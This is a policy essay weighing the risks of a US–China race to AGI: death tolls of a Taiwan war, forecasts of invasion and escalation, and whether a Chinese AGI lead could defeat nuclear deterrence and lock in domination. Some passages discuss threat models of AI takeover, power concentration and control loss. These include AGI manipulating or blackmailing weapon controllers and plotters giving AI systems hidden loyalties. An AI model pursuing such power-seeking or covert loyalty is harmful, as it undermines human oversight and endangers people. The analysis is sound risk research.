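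Scientists also disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot would stay too low to have much effect on the climate. Critics including Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, replied that the team had assumed too little fuel in the target area and had stopped the fire simulation too soon. The result depends on details such as how densely a city is built and whether its fires merge into a firestorm, and researchers can't test these effects by experiment.

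A 2025 US National Academies report, requested by Congress, found large uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the fires, the soot, the climate and the food supply. The committee called for better data and more comparison between models. The report therefore gives no reason to treat five billion deaths as the expected result of a general nuclear exchange, or to leave famine out of the estimate.

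Limited nuclear use on Taiwan is much less likely to cause a global famine. In the CSIS–MIT game, China typically fired between three and 35 weapons at the island, mostly at troops outside the cities, where there is less to burn. That is far fewer than the 100 city strikes in Xia and colleagues' smallest case.

Five billion deaths would fall short of extinction, leaving about three billion of the world's roughly eight billion people alive. In the study, some countries, including Australia, could still grow enough food for their people. Survivors might take generations to recover, or might never rebuild what was lost.

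The size of the famine also affects how war compares with loss of control of AI. If a general nuclear exchange killed five billion people, extinction would be only 1.6 times as bad, compared with eight times as bad in the earlier example of a billion deaths. Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war to prevent extinction by AI, but the case for doing so is much weaker on the higher estimate.

### What the range of deaths does to expected harm

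A general exchange can dominate the expected harm of a war even if it is very unlikely. Suppose that a conventional war would kill 100,000 people and a general exchange 300 million. These are round numbers within the ranges above. If a war had only one chance in 3,000 of ending in a general exchange, the exchange would add 100,000 expected deaths, as many as the conventional war itself. Now suppose that the chance is 2%, which is an invention:

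- deaths in the conventional war: 100,000
- expected deaths from a general exchange: 0.02 × 300,000,000 = 6,000,000
- total expected deaths if a war begins: 6,100,000

The effect of racing on escalation may therefore matter more than its effect on the chance of war. If racing raised the chance of a war from 10% to 12% and changed nothing else, it would add 0.02 × 6,100,000 = 122,000 expected deaths. If it left the chance of war at 10% but raised the chance that a war ended in a general exchange from 2% to 3%, it would add 0.10 × 0.01 × 300,000,000 = 300,000.

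The table below summarizes the estimates. The row for limited nuclear use adds deaths from nuclear strikes on Taiwan to deaths from conventional fighting, and assumes no further nuclear strikes. The conventional estimate ranges from 15,000, roughly the number of troops killed in the CSIS base scenario, to the German Marshall Fund's casualty total, counting every casualty as a death.

| Kind of war | Deaths | Main uncertainty |
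|---|---|---|
| Short blockade | Dozens | Whether anyone fires on the escorts, and whether food and fuel get through |
| Conventional invasion | About 15,000 to 210,000 | Length of the war and deaths among Taiwanese civilians |
| Limited nuclear use on Taiwan | About 100,000 to 600,000 | Number and size of the weapons, and how close they fall to cities |
| General exchange aimed mainly at nuclear forces | Tens of millions | Radiation, and how many cities are near the targets |
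| General exchange including all-out attacks on cities | Hundreds of millions | American deaths, for which the game gives no total |
| General exchange followed by global famine | Up to about five billion | How much soot reaches the stratosphere, and whether trade in food continues |

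## How likely a war is, and how much of the risk racing adds

Many people have estimated how likely China is to invade Taiwan, but hardly anyone has estimated how much racing to AGI changes that likelihood. Only the change matters for the choice between racing and restraint, though forecasts of the overall risk still help because they give some idea of how large the change could be.

### US intelligence and the 2027 date

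In its March 2026 threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. It expected Beijing to spend 2026 working towards unification by means short of war. It also said Chinese officials recognize that a landing would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. The assessment's section on Taiwan gives no percentages.

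By October, US officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times that relies on four anonymous sources. One reason is Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which has delayed military preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. Another is Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hope will produce a friendlier government. But if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term, and especially if President Lai Ching-te stays in office, the sources expect Beijing to consider force more seriously. If the sources are right, some of the risk has moved to 2028 and later, when a crisis would also be more likely to coincide with a struggle over AGI.

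The 2027 date became famous in February 2023, when William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Xi had told his armed forces to be ready to invade by that year. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, points out that the March assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of this remark. It does not contradict the remark itself, which was only about readiness. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) contrasts the March assessment with the Pentagon's view in late 2025. That view was also about capability, since the Pentagon thought China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027.

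Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, calls the 2027 countdown a mirage. Liu grew up in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, and describes a building boom there that includes an airport three kilometres from Taiwanese-held Kinmen. China also subsidizes companies in Fujian that hire young Taiwanese. A government expecting war soon might hesitate to invest so much within range of Taiwan's guns. But the new airports and railways could also move troops, and the boom is weak evidence about the chance of war over a decade.

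The Washington Times (2026) reports that some China experts call the intelligence agencies' assessment faulty. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese research organization, notes that the public version considers only an invasion, not China's other military options. This second criticism seems more important here, since a blockade could also bring Chinese and American ships into combat.

### Forecasts and surveys

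By November 2025, 886 people had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) on the forecasting site Metaculus. They put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 10%. An older set of Metaculus answers, from some time after January 2025, put it at 20%. Forecasts on a companion question about a full-scale blockade were much higher, but came from only 90 people. The other forecast in the table below comes from *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money.

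| Event | Estimate | Date of estimate | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | November 2025 | 886 forecasters |
| Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | Undated (May 2025 or later) | Play-money bettors |
| Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | November 2025 | 90 forecasters |
| Full-scale blockade before 2035 | 70% | November 2025 | 90 forecasters |

If both invasion figures were right, 2028 and 2029 would account for more than 20 percentage points of the risk. That fits the intelligence officials' view that the danger rises starting in 2028, but the play-money bettors may be too pessimistic.

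Expert surveys sound more alarming, partly because their questions are different. The Council on Foreign Relations asked experts about conflicts that might occur in 2026. The Nation Thailand's *Global flashpoints* describes the Taiwan item as a severe crisis, set off by Chinese pressure, that draws in other countries, including the United States. The experts rated its likelihood "moderate", which means an even chance on the council's scale. Such a crisis need not involve an invasion or any combat. The experts also gave at least even odds to 28 of the 30 conflicts listed, which suggests they gave high ratings readily.

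The Atlantic Council, a research organization in Washington, surveyed 447 specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025 for its *Global Foresight 2036*. Seventy percent believed China would try to take Taiwan by force by 2036, according to TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*. The figure was 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. The 65% figure, from the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035*, includes respondents who agreed only "somewhat" that China would make an attempt.

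The share of respondents who expect an attack can differ from the average probability they give it, so neither 65% nor 70% is the probability of an attack. If 70% of respondents think an attack is 55% likely and the other 30% think it is 20% likely, then 70% expect an attack, but the average probability is 0.70 × 55% + 0.30 × 20% = 44.5%.

### From an invasion to a nuclear war

None of these numbers is the chance of a war between the United States and China, because the United States might stay out. McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, go from an invasion to a nuclear war in three steps:

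- chance that China invades Taiwan within ten years: 37%
- chance that the United States intervenes if China invades: 50%
- chance of nuclear war if the United States intervenes: 5%
- chance of all three: 0.37 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.9%

The first two steps alone give an 18.5% chance of a US–China war. McGuire, who did the analysis, forecasts conflicts as a hobby and claims no expertise. His own estimate for the first step is 25%, but he uses the 37% given by about 800 forecasters. For the second step, American intervention, he uses his own 50% instead of the 62% on Metaculus because he thinks the Trump administration is less willing to fight for other countries. He doesn't go lower because China might attack American bases first and leave the US little choice.

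The 5% is a guess. McGuire thinks nuclear powers would settle on limits to the fighting fairly quickly, as they have in past conflicts, and that most of the danger comes from accidents. For example, an American strike on anti-ship missiles might also destroy Chinese nuclear missiles and look like the start of a nuclear attack. He mentions one group's forecast of about 1% for a conflict between India and Pakistan. The wargames discussed earlier are consistent with figures as high as about 50% if China invades and American forces fight.

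Changing the links shows which one matters most:

| Invasion | US intervention | Nuclear war if the US fights | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 50% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 37% | 62% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 37% | 50% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 37% | 50% | 50% | 9.3% |
| 25% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 37% | 62% | 50% | 11.5% |

The result ranges from about 0.1% to 11.5%, and nearly all of that spread comes from the third link. More precise forecasts of an invasion would therefore not narrow the estimate much.

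The links also affect each other. A firm US promise to defend Taiwan would make intervention more likely but might make invasion less likely. Suppose the promise raised the chance of intervention to 80% and halved the chance of invasion to 18.5%. The chance of nuclear war would then fall to 0.7%, even though intervention had become much more likely.

The chain leaves out blockades. The 90 forecasters put the chance of one before 2035 at 70%. If that is right, and one blockade in ten led to US–China combat (an invented rate), the chance of a war from a blockade would be 7%. Some of those wars would also involve an invasion, so adding the 7% to the 18.5% would count those wars twice.

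McGuire and Ottinger also add 0.6 points for a higher risk of an AI or biological catastrophe, because an invasion would end US–China cooperation. This brings their total to 1.5 points. But the 0.9% already accounts for the chance that no invasion happens, while the 0.6 appears to be conditional on one. If the 0.6 also has to be multiplied by 37%, it falls to about 0.2, and the total to about 1.1 points.

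### How racing could add to the risk

Racing could make war more likely by giving China a reason to attack the American AI programme. China's motive would be fear that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, but Burdette and Demelash argued in a 2025 RAND paper that preventive attack is rarely attractive. China's leaders would have to believe that the United States was close to such an advantage, that an attack would delay it long enough to matter, and that the resulting war would be better than falling behind. If each of these beliefs had a 20% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a frightening scenario can add less than one percentage point to the risk of war.

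Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists ways to attack an AI programme short of war, including cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. The victim might not know who was responsible, so the threat of retaliation is a poor deterrent. But these options also give China less reason to start a war over Taiwan, because it could do some of the same damage in secret.

China might instead go to war over chips. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes Beijing considering an invasion of Taiwan because it is short of computing power. The scenario shows how China might come to consider this, but not how likely that is. Capturing working factories would be difficult because they need foreign equipment and specialists who might flee, but denying them to the United States would be much easier.

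Racing is also connected to the risk of war more indirectly. In its March threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence says that China threatens to use force partly in response to what Beijing sees as an American attempt to use Taiwan to hold China back. An American AGI programme that ran on Taiwanese chips, with the declared aim of beating China, would fit that suspicion well. The Office also expects China to speed up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI, which would leave it with less to lose from a war.

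Third, racing could make a Taiwan crisis harder to settle. Several runs of the CSIS–MIT wargame ended with a ceasefire that left Chinese troops holding part of the island. An American president who thought Taiwanese chips would decide the race to AGI might reject such a ceasefire, or might join a war he would otherwise have stayed out of. If the chance of an invasion is 25%, raising the chance of American intervention from 50% to 55% adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of a US–China war. This route seems the most plausible of the three. It requires only that racing make Washington value the chips more, even if neither government believes in a decisive advantage.

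### How racing could lower the risk

Better American technology might deter China. According to the threat assessment, Beijing will consider its own military readiness and the likelihood of American intervention when deciding whether to use force. A US official quoted by The Straits Times said China has learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that it must move fast and avoid a long conflict. If AI gave American forces a better chance of preventing a quick Chinese victory, invading would look less attractive. But this benefit would come from AI that the armed forces had deployed around Taiwan, and Washington could pursue much of that without racing to AGI.

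Sarah Kreps makes a different argument in her chapter of the book she wrote with colleagues. She thinks states are most likely to blunder into war when they are unsure what their rivals can do, because they then assume the worst. AI makes this problem severe because satellites can count missiles but can't see progress hidden in code and private data centres. She therefore considers the years before AGI the most dangerous and thinks getting through them faster would be safer. Once AGI exists, she hopes governments will use it to predict how a rival would interpret actions such as a blockade or sanctions. If both sides made similar predictions, misunderstandings would cause fewer crises.

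How much racing could lower the risk of war depends on how much sooner it brings AGI. A 12.5% chance of war over ten years is about 1.3% a year. If AGI arrived one year earlier and the danger then disappeared, racing would lower the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. Kreps expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, so on her timeline racing might save more than one year. But the danger would probably not disappear, because better predictions would not remove China's reasons for wanting Taiwan.

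The main objection to Kreps's argument is that a race is likely to be secretive. Kreps assumes that each government can follow the other's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. She concedes that a state which reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could lose out. States that are racing have the most to lose from this, and Aschenbrenner's version of the race would lock down the American labs. Her argument therefore supports fast development that rivals can observe, which differs from most proposals for racing. If racing shortened the period before AGI but made progress harder to observe, it might not reduce the danger at all.

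### A range for the added risk

We can use the same chain to estimate a rough range for the risk of war. McGuire personally estimates a 25% chance of invasion within ten years and a 50% chance of American intervention, which together give a 12.5% chance of a US–China war. The table below treats this as the risk under restraint, but he was forecasting a world in which American companies were already moving fast, so the true figure for restraint could be somewhat higher or lower. The racing figures are judgements about how much each mechanism might change the probability of each link.

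| Policy and its effect | Invasion | US intervention | US–China war | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | |
| Racing, which mostly deters China | 21% | 50% | 10.5% | −2.0 points |
| Racing, with a small net effect | 26% | 53% | 13.8% | +1.3 points |
| Racing, which provokes China and commits Washington | 29% | 60% | 17.4% | +4.9 points |

A defensible estimate is therefore that racing changes the risk of a US–China war over Taiwan by about −2 to +5 percentage points over ten years, with an increase of one or two points as a reasonable middle value. The range leans towards an increase because a race gives Washington another reason to fight for the chips, while much of the deterrence is available without a race. The estimate could be above five points for someone who expects China to see AGI as a matter of survival, or below minus two for someone who is persuaded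 by Kreps and confident that the race would be open.

Racing adds much less to the risk of nuclear war than to the risk of war overall. If a US–China war has a 5% chance of turning nuclear, racing raises the risk of nuclear war from 0.63% to 0.69% in the middle case. If racing also raised that 5% chance to 6%, the risk would be 0.83%. Most of the increase would then come from the greater chance of escalation, which is even harder to forecast than war.

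There is very little direct evidence on how racing changes the risk of war. The intelligence assessments and forecasts above estimate the danger without separating out the effect of racing, and the arguments about preventive attack and clearer expectations rely on reasoning about incentives. Nuclear powers have never raced to AGI, so there is no historical record to check. Researchers could ask forecasters for the chance of war with and without a US–China agreement to slow AI development, which would at least be the right comparison. But the difference might not all be due to the agreement, because two governments able to sign one would probably be less likely to fight anyway.

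## How likely and how harmful Chinese AGI leadership would be

The outcome that advocates of racing fear most from Chinese AGI leadership requires four steps, though they tend to treat it as a single disaster. China would have to take the lead if the United States slowed down, turn that lead into a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed country, use the advantage to dominate other countries, and sustain that domination. Multiplying the chances of the four steps gives the chance of the whole sequence, as with the steps from an invasion of Taiwan to a nuclear war.

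### The gap between American and Chinese AI

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into one index of capability. In its data, which run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models.

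Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, instead reports that the gap has "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The disagreement is probably due in part to how the gap is measured. The chapter's company ratings come from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic had 1,503 points in March and Alibaba had 1,449. Under the usual rating formula, a 54-point gap means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. Many everyday questions don't need a frontier model, so the vote could be this close even if the American model were much better at difficult work.

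CAISI's results show that the measured gap depends heavily on the test. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model is only about two months behind. It scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Companies can tune their models to public tests, so the private result is probably the better guide. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

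The gap also changed during the year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the leading Chinese model scored 47 on one widely used index and the leading American model 65. A change in the index's method explains some of that, and tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, which reportedly led Zhipu to postpone releases, may also explain some of it. The gap could grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware.

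The difference in computing power is larger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organization, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates from 2025 data that the United States has five times as much as China. This second figure compares countries rather than leading labs, so the two aren't quite comparable.

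### If the United States slows down alone

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". He seems to assume that Chinese companies would progress just as fast without American companies to follow.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs probably wouldn't overtake American ones. They rely partly on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also adopt techniques that American labs have already shown to work, and buy training material months later at a much lower price. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. Saif Khan, a researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *China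 increasingly depends on copying American AI*, likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The article suggests that China can briefly advance faster than America by copying it, but can't overtake it.

For this reason tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want analysts to estimate the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. A simple model shows how far the answer can differ from today's gap. Suppose American companies cut their pace by half, an invented figure, while China keeps its own pace:

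- if China starts seven months behind and needs no help, it draws level after 14 months, because it gains half a month every month
- if its own work alone would leave it 14 months behind, it draws level after 28 months

In the second case, Chinese labs could get close sooner by copying, but they would need their own innovations to take the lead. The true figure is probably in between. The calculation leaves out the help that a copied model good at AI research would give Chinese labs in making their own discoveries. Domestic chips could also improve faster than expected.

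Some forms of slowing would set the United States back even less. If companies kept developing models but tested them for an extra six months before release, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from each new American model. Capabilities would still grow at the same pace, so the delay would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of a model inside the lab.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, rejects other reasons for expecting China to surge ahead. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which worried Aschenbrenner in 2024, but Qian argues that electricity is of little use without advanced chips and memory. She also found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead the United States would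 need before it could slow down. If policymakers would always want a larger lead, no evidence about the gap could justify slowing down.

An American slowdown of about a year seems unlikely to put China ahead (perhaps a 10% chance), but a halt of many years that China did not join probably would. Even if the US races, China could still get ahead by stealing a finished model or making a breakthrough of its own. And if Chinese labs advance by following American ones, a faster American pace also speeds up China.

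### If both countries slow down by agreement

Under an agreement, China could take the lead only by cheating or by making better use of the time. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks inspectors could make cheating on frontier systems difficult. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could compare the computing work a country declares with the capacity of its known chips, and reduce the unexplained capacity to an acceptable level. A secret Chinese project would have to run on that unexplained capacity, and Chinese labs already have far less computing power than American ones.

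He concedes that nobody could police the many smaller systems. Historical arms-control agreements also took years to prepare, and no such agreement exists for AGI now. But arguments against the United States stopping alone don't necessarily count against negotiating. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead is 60% likely after a long American halt could consistently think it 10% likely under a verified joint slowdown.

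### Whether a lead would defeat nuclear deterrence

Leading on tests of AI models falls far short of being able to dominate another country. Bauschard asks whether the supposed lead is in cyberattack, drones, science or something else, whether the other side could counter it, and whether it would survive the next release. A country also needs factories to turn a better drone design into a fleet. This part of his argument is less reassuring for Americans than he seems to intend, because China is very good at manufacturing and might turn a lead in models into weapons faster than the United States could.

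The American nuclear arsenal would be the greatest obstacle to China using AGI to coerce other countries. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) take seriously Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI could overcome this obstacle with better sensors and swarms of drones. Cyberattacks might also interrupt the systems that carry launch orders. The first country with AGI could then become the only one with usable nuclear weapons, and could demand tribute or annex territory.

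But they are unsure that AGI could do this. Nuclear warheads are primitive by modern standards, and nobody can hack a weapon that is not on a network. Churning seawater limits how far the sound of a submarine's engine carries. They also expect threatened countries to take dangerous steps to protect their arsenals. A government might let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fired automatically unless someone regularly stopped it. It might also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Such measures could preserve deterrence while making an accidental nuclear war more likely.

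In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon is much more confident that deterrence would survive. He argues that an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys and move its forces at random, which even a superintelligence could not predict without more information. Even perfect missile defence would not protect the attacker, because the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities or hide them on the seabed. The defender's submarines could also patrol large lakes, out of reach of the attacker's navy.

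Near-perfect performance against each submarine might not be good enough for an attacker. In a hypothetical case where the attacker has to destroy ten submarines and has a 95% chance against each, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% it is still only about 90%, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. A single breakthrough that made the oceans transparent might expose every submarine at once, and the calculation would then understate the attacker's chance of success.

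Fearon makes an exception for AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's weapons, because he is not sure what anyone could do about it. But he argues that an argument in which AGI can have any power consistent with physics cannot guide policy. It would not favour racing either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such a power. This is a fair reply to unlimited speculation, but it does not rule out more modest forms of manipulation.

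Goldstein and Salib disagree with Fearon less than it first appears. They treat the defeat of deterrence as an open possibility, while he thinks it is unlikely but accepts that attempts to defeat it could start a dangerous arms race. Fearon's argument seems stronger, at least for a lead of a year or two, and especially if China holds the lead. China would have to disarm the United States, which has more warheads and keeps many of them on submarines at sea. China's smaller arsenal would be an easier target for an American first strike, so an American lead may threaten China more than a Chinese lead of the same length would threaten the United States.

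A Chinese lead could do serious harm even if deterrence held. Goldstein and Salib think China could then win conventional conflicts in places where the United States would not risk a nuclear war, such as the South China Sea. The United States would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory. Taiwan might be one of the places the United States would not risk a nuclear war over. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risk and the side that cares more can bid higher, and Beijing may well care more about Taiwan than Washington does.

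### What a winner does when the loser catches up

A decisive advantage also has to last long enough to use. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year before China and asks what it would do next. China would then know that AGI was possible, have many hints about how to build it, and start an emergency programme. The United States could attack that programme with cyberweapons or bombs, share its AGI in a deal, or enjoy a year of fast growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Attacking risks the war that the lead was supposed to make winnable, and settling for a year of growth lets China catch up. Gwern asks advocates of racing which option they would choose and why a government would actually take it.

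Aschenbrenner answers that the winner would use its lead to offer China a deal. The offer works best if a year's lead keeps growing, because it would lose its force within a year or so if China could catch up. Gwern compares the situation to the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union built even though the United States had the only atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949.

If China took the lead because the United States had chosen to slow down, American companies could start again, with far more computing power than their Chinese competitors. Beijing would have to use its lead quickly or lose it. So anyone who thinks an American lead wouldn't be decisive within a year can't assume that a Chinese lead would end in domination. But there is good reason to fear a lead by either country if the first AGI is likely to improve itself faster than anyone can follow.

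### What Beijing would want

China's published AI goals are mostly economic. In its 2017 plan, the government aimed to raise its AI industry's competitiveness to a "world-leading level" by 2030 (quoted in Futurism, 2026). Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the armed forces and security services have also long wanted AI for defence and attack. These goals are consistent with a government that wants to be rich and well armed, but they don't establish what it would do if nobody could resist it.

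China's wider conduct gives mixed evidence about how harmful its leadership in AGI would be. Beijing has vowed to take Taiwan and presses disputed claims in the South China Sea, and its repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong shows how it can treat people already under its rule. But China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and since 1964 it has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. This restraint is weak evidence, because China was weaker than the United States throughout that period. It may have avoided wars it could lose, and may behave differently once it is certain to win.

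"Domination" also covers outcomes of very different severity. With a decisive advantage, Beijing would probably force Taiwan to submit and push American forces out of the western Pacific. It might then dictate other countries' foreign policies or punish their citizens for criticizing it. There is little evidence that it plans to rule the whole world or remake other countries in its own image, which would be much larger projects. But the Party might come to rule the world without having planned to, by disarming its rivals out of fear that they would catch up and then refusing to give up control.

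### Whether the domination would last

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it had enough power to defeat any outside threat. People die and institutions drift from their founders' aims, but a digital system can store a detailed set of goals, keep many copies and correct errors. AI systems loyal to those goals could then enforce them.

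The argument is about what would be possible, not how likely anyone would be to do it. It also depends on AI reliably pursuing the goals its makers chose. If Beijing could not solve misalignment, it could not use AI to preserve its rule, and the danger would instead be losing control of the AI. Because these two outcomes are mutually exclusive, the probabilities an analyst gives them after a Chinese victory cannot add up to more than 100%.

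In a 2008 book chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan made one of the few numerical estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25% if only one country was left. In his view, totalitarian governments have tended to soften when a new leader lost faith in the system or when people could see that life was better in other countries. If only one country was left, people could no longer make that comparison.

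The 25% is the more relevant figure if China already dominates the world, though it may be too low. He gave it for any single world government, including one that never becomes totalitarian, so on his numbers a totalitarian one would have at least a 25% chance of lasting. But he said his numbers were guesses, and he was not writing about AGI or China. An entrenched order can also change, as China's did when Mao's successors abandoned much of his economic system within a few years of his death in 1976. AGI could make such a change less likely by continuing to carry out a leader's instructions after he dies.

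### Power concentration under American leadership

Preventing Chinese leadership would not guarantee a free world, because the United States could suffer the kind of coup that Katzke and Futerman fear. Fearon cites a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could carry one out. The plotters could create a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them, or give seemingly ordinary systems a hidden loyalty to one person.

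The United States has stronger protections than China against someone using AGI to seize power, including elections, independent courts, a free press and several competing AI companies. Racing could weaken some of these protections. A secret national project would put the most capable systems under one chain of command, and officials could cite the threat from China to avoid questions from Congress or the press. A president or company executive who seized power this way might be as hard to remove as the Chinese Communist Party.

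The value of preventing Chinese AGI leadership is therefore only the difference between the expected outcomes under Chinese and American leadership. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of lasting tyranny were 20% under Chinese leadership and 5% under American leadership, American leadership would lower the risk by 15 percentage points, not 20. The benefit would be smaller still for someone who thought an American tyranny would be worse than a Chinese one, though few people in this debate do. Most would also expect an American-led world to be better than a Chinese-led one if neither became a tyranny.

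### Multiplying the four links

The table gives a cautious and an alarmed estimate for each link. The first column is for a slowdown of about a year or a verified agreement, and the second is for a long American halt that China does not join. The percentages are judgements chosen to fit the arguments above.

| Link | Cautious | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| China leads if the United States slows | 10% | 60% |
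| The lead becomes a decisive advantage | 5% | 50% |
| Beijing uses it to dominate | 20% | 70% |
| The domination lasts | 10% | 50% |
| All four | 0.01% | 10.5% |

The alarmed result is about 1,000 times the cautious one, though no single link differs by more than a factor of ten. Neither result is yet the benefit of racing, because China might lead even if the United States raced. Suppose that chance is 5% in the cautious case and 20% in the alarmed one. Racing then lowers the first link by 5 and 40 points, and the chance of lasting Chinese domination by:

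- cautious: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.005%
- alarmed: 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 7%

The risk of American tyranny must be subtracted from these figures. If the United States leads whenever racing keeps China from leading, and a small American group would seize and use a decisive advantage 10% of the time, then, with the other probabilities unchanged, racing adds 0.0025 percentage points to the chance of a lasting American tyranny in the cautious case and 1 point in the alarmed case. The net reduction in the chance of a lasting tyranny is then 0.0025 points and 6 points, respectively. The American risk cancels half of the benefit in the cautious case but only a seventh in the alarmed case, because the cautious analyst also thinks Beijing is less likely to abuse its power.

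The multiplication includes only lasting domination. In the alarmed case, China would have a 21% chance of dominating other countries for at least some time if the United States halted for a long period (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70), and even a few decades of domination would be a grave harm. China could also take Taiwan or control the South China Sea without a decisive advantage. Advocates of racing can reasonably count these harms too, but they can't reasonably treat them as being as severe as permanent tyranny.

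The fourth link has the least evidence. Nobody has ever governed with AGI, the lock-in argument shows only what might be possible, and Caplan's figures are guesses. The third link is at least supported by a record of Chinese conduct, and the first by measurements. The second link creates the largest difference between the two columns, and people could study it now, for example by examining whether better sensors could track submarines or whether a defender could hide its launchers from such sensors. Goldstein and Salib ask military and AI experts to do that work together, and admit that their analysis is only a start.

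## How much racing raises the risk of losing control of AI

The United States could build AGI first and then lose control of it. As with war, there are many estimates of the overall risk but almost none of how much racing adds to it.

### What the surveys ask

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest results, published in September 2026, come from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the main question asked for the chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported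 a median of 5% in the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers.

The question covers more than misalignment. A plague that terrorists designed with AI's help would count if it killed everyone, even if the AI did as it was told. The answers may also depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation instead, the answer was 2098. Only about 10% of the invited researchers took part, and AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents people at the leading AI companies.

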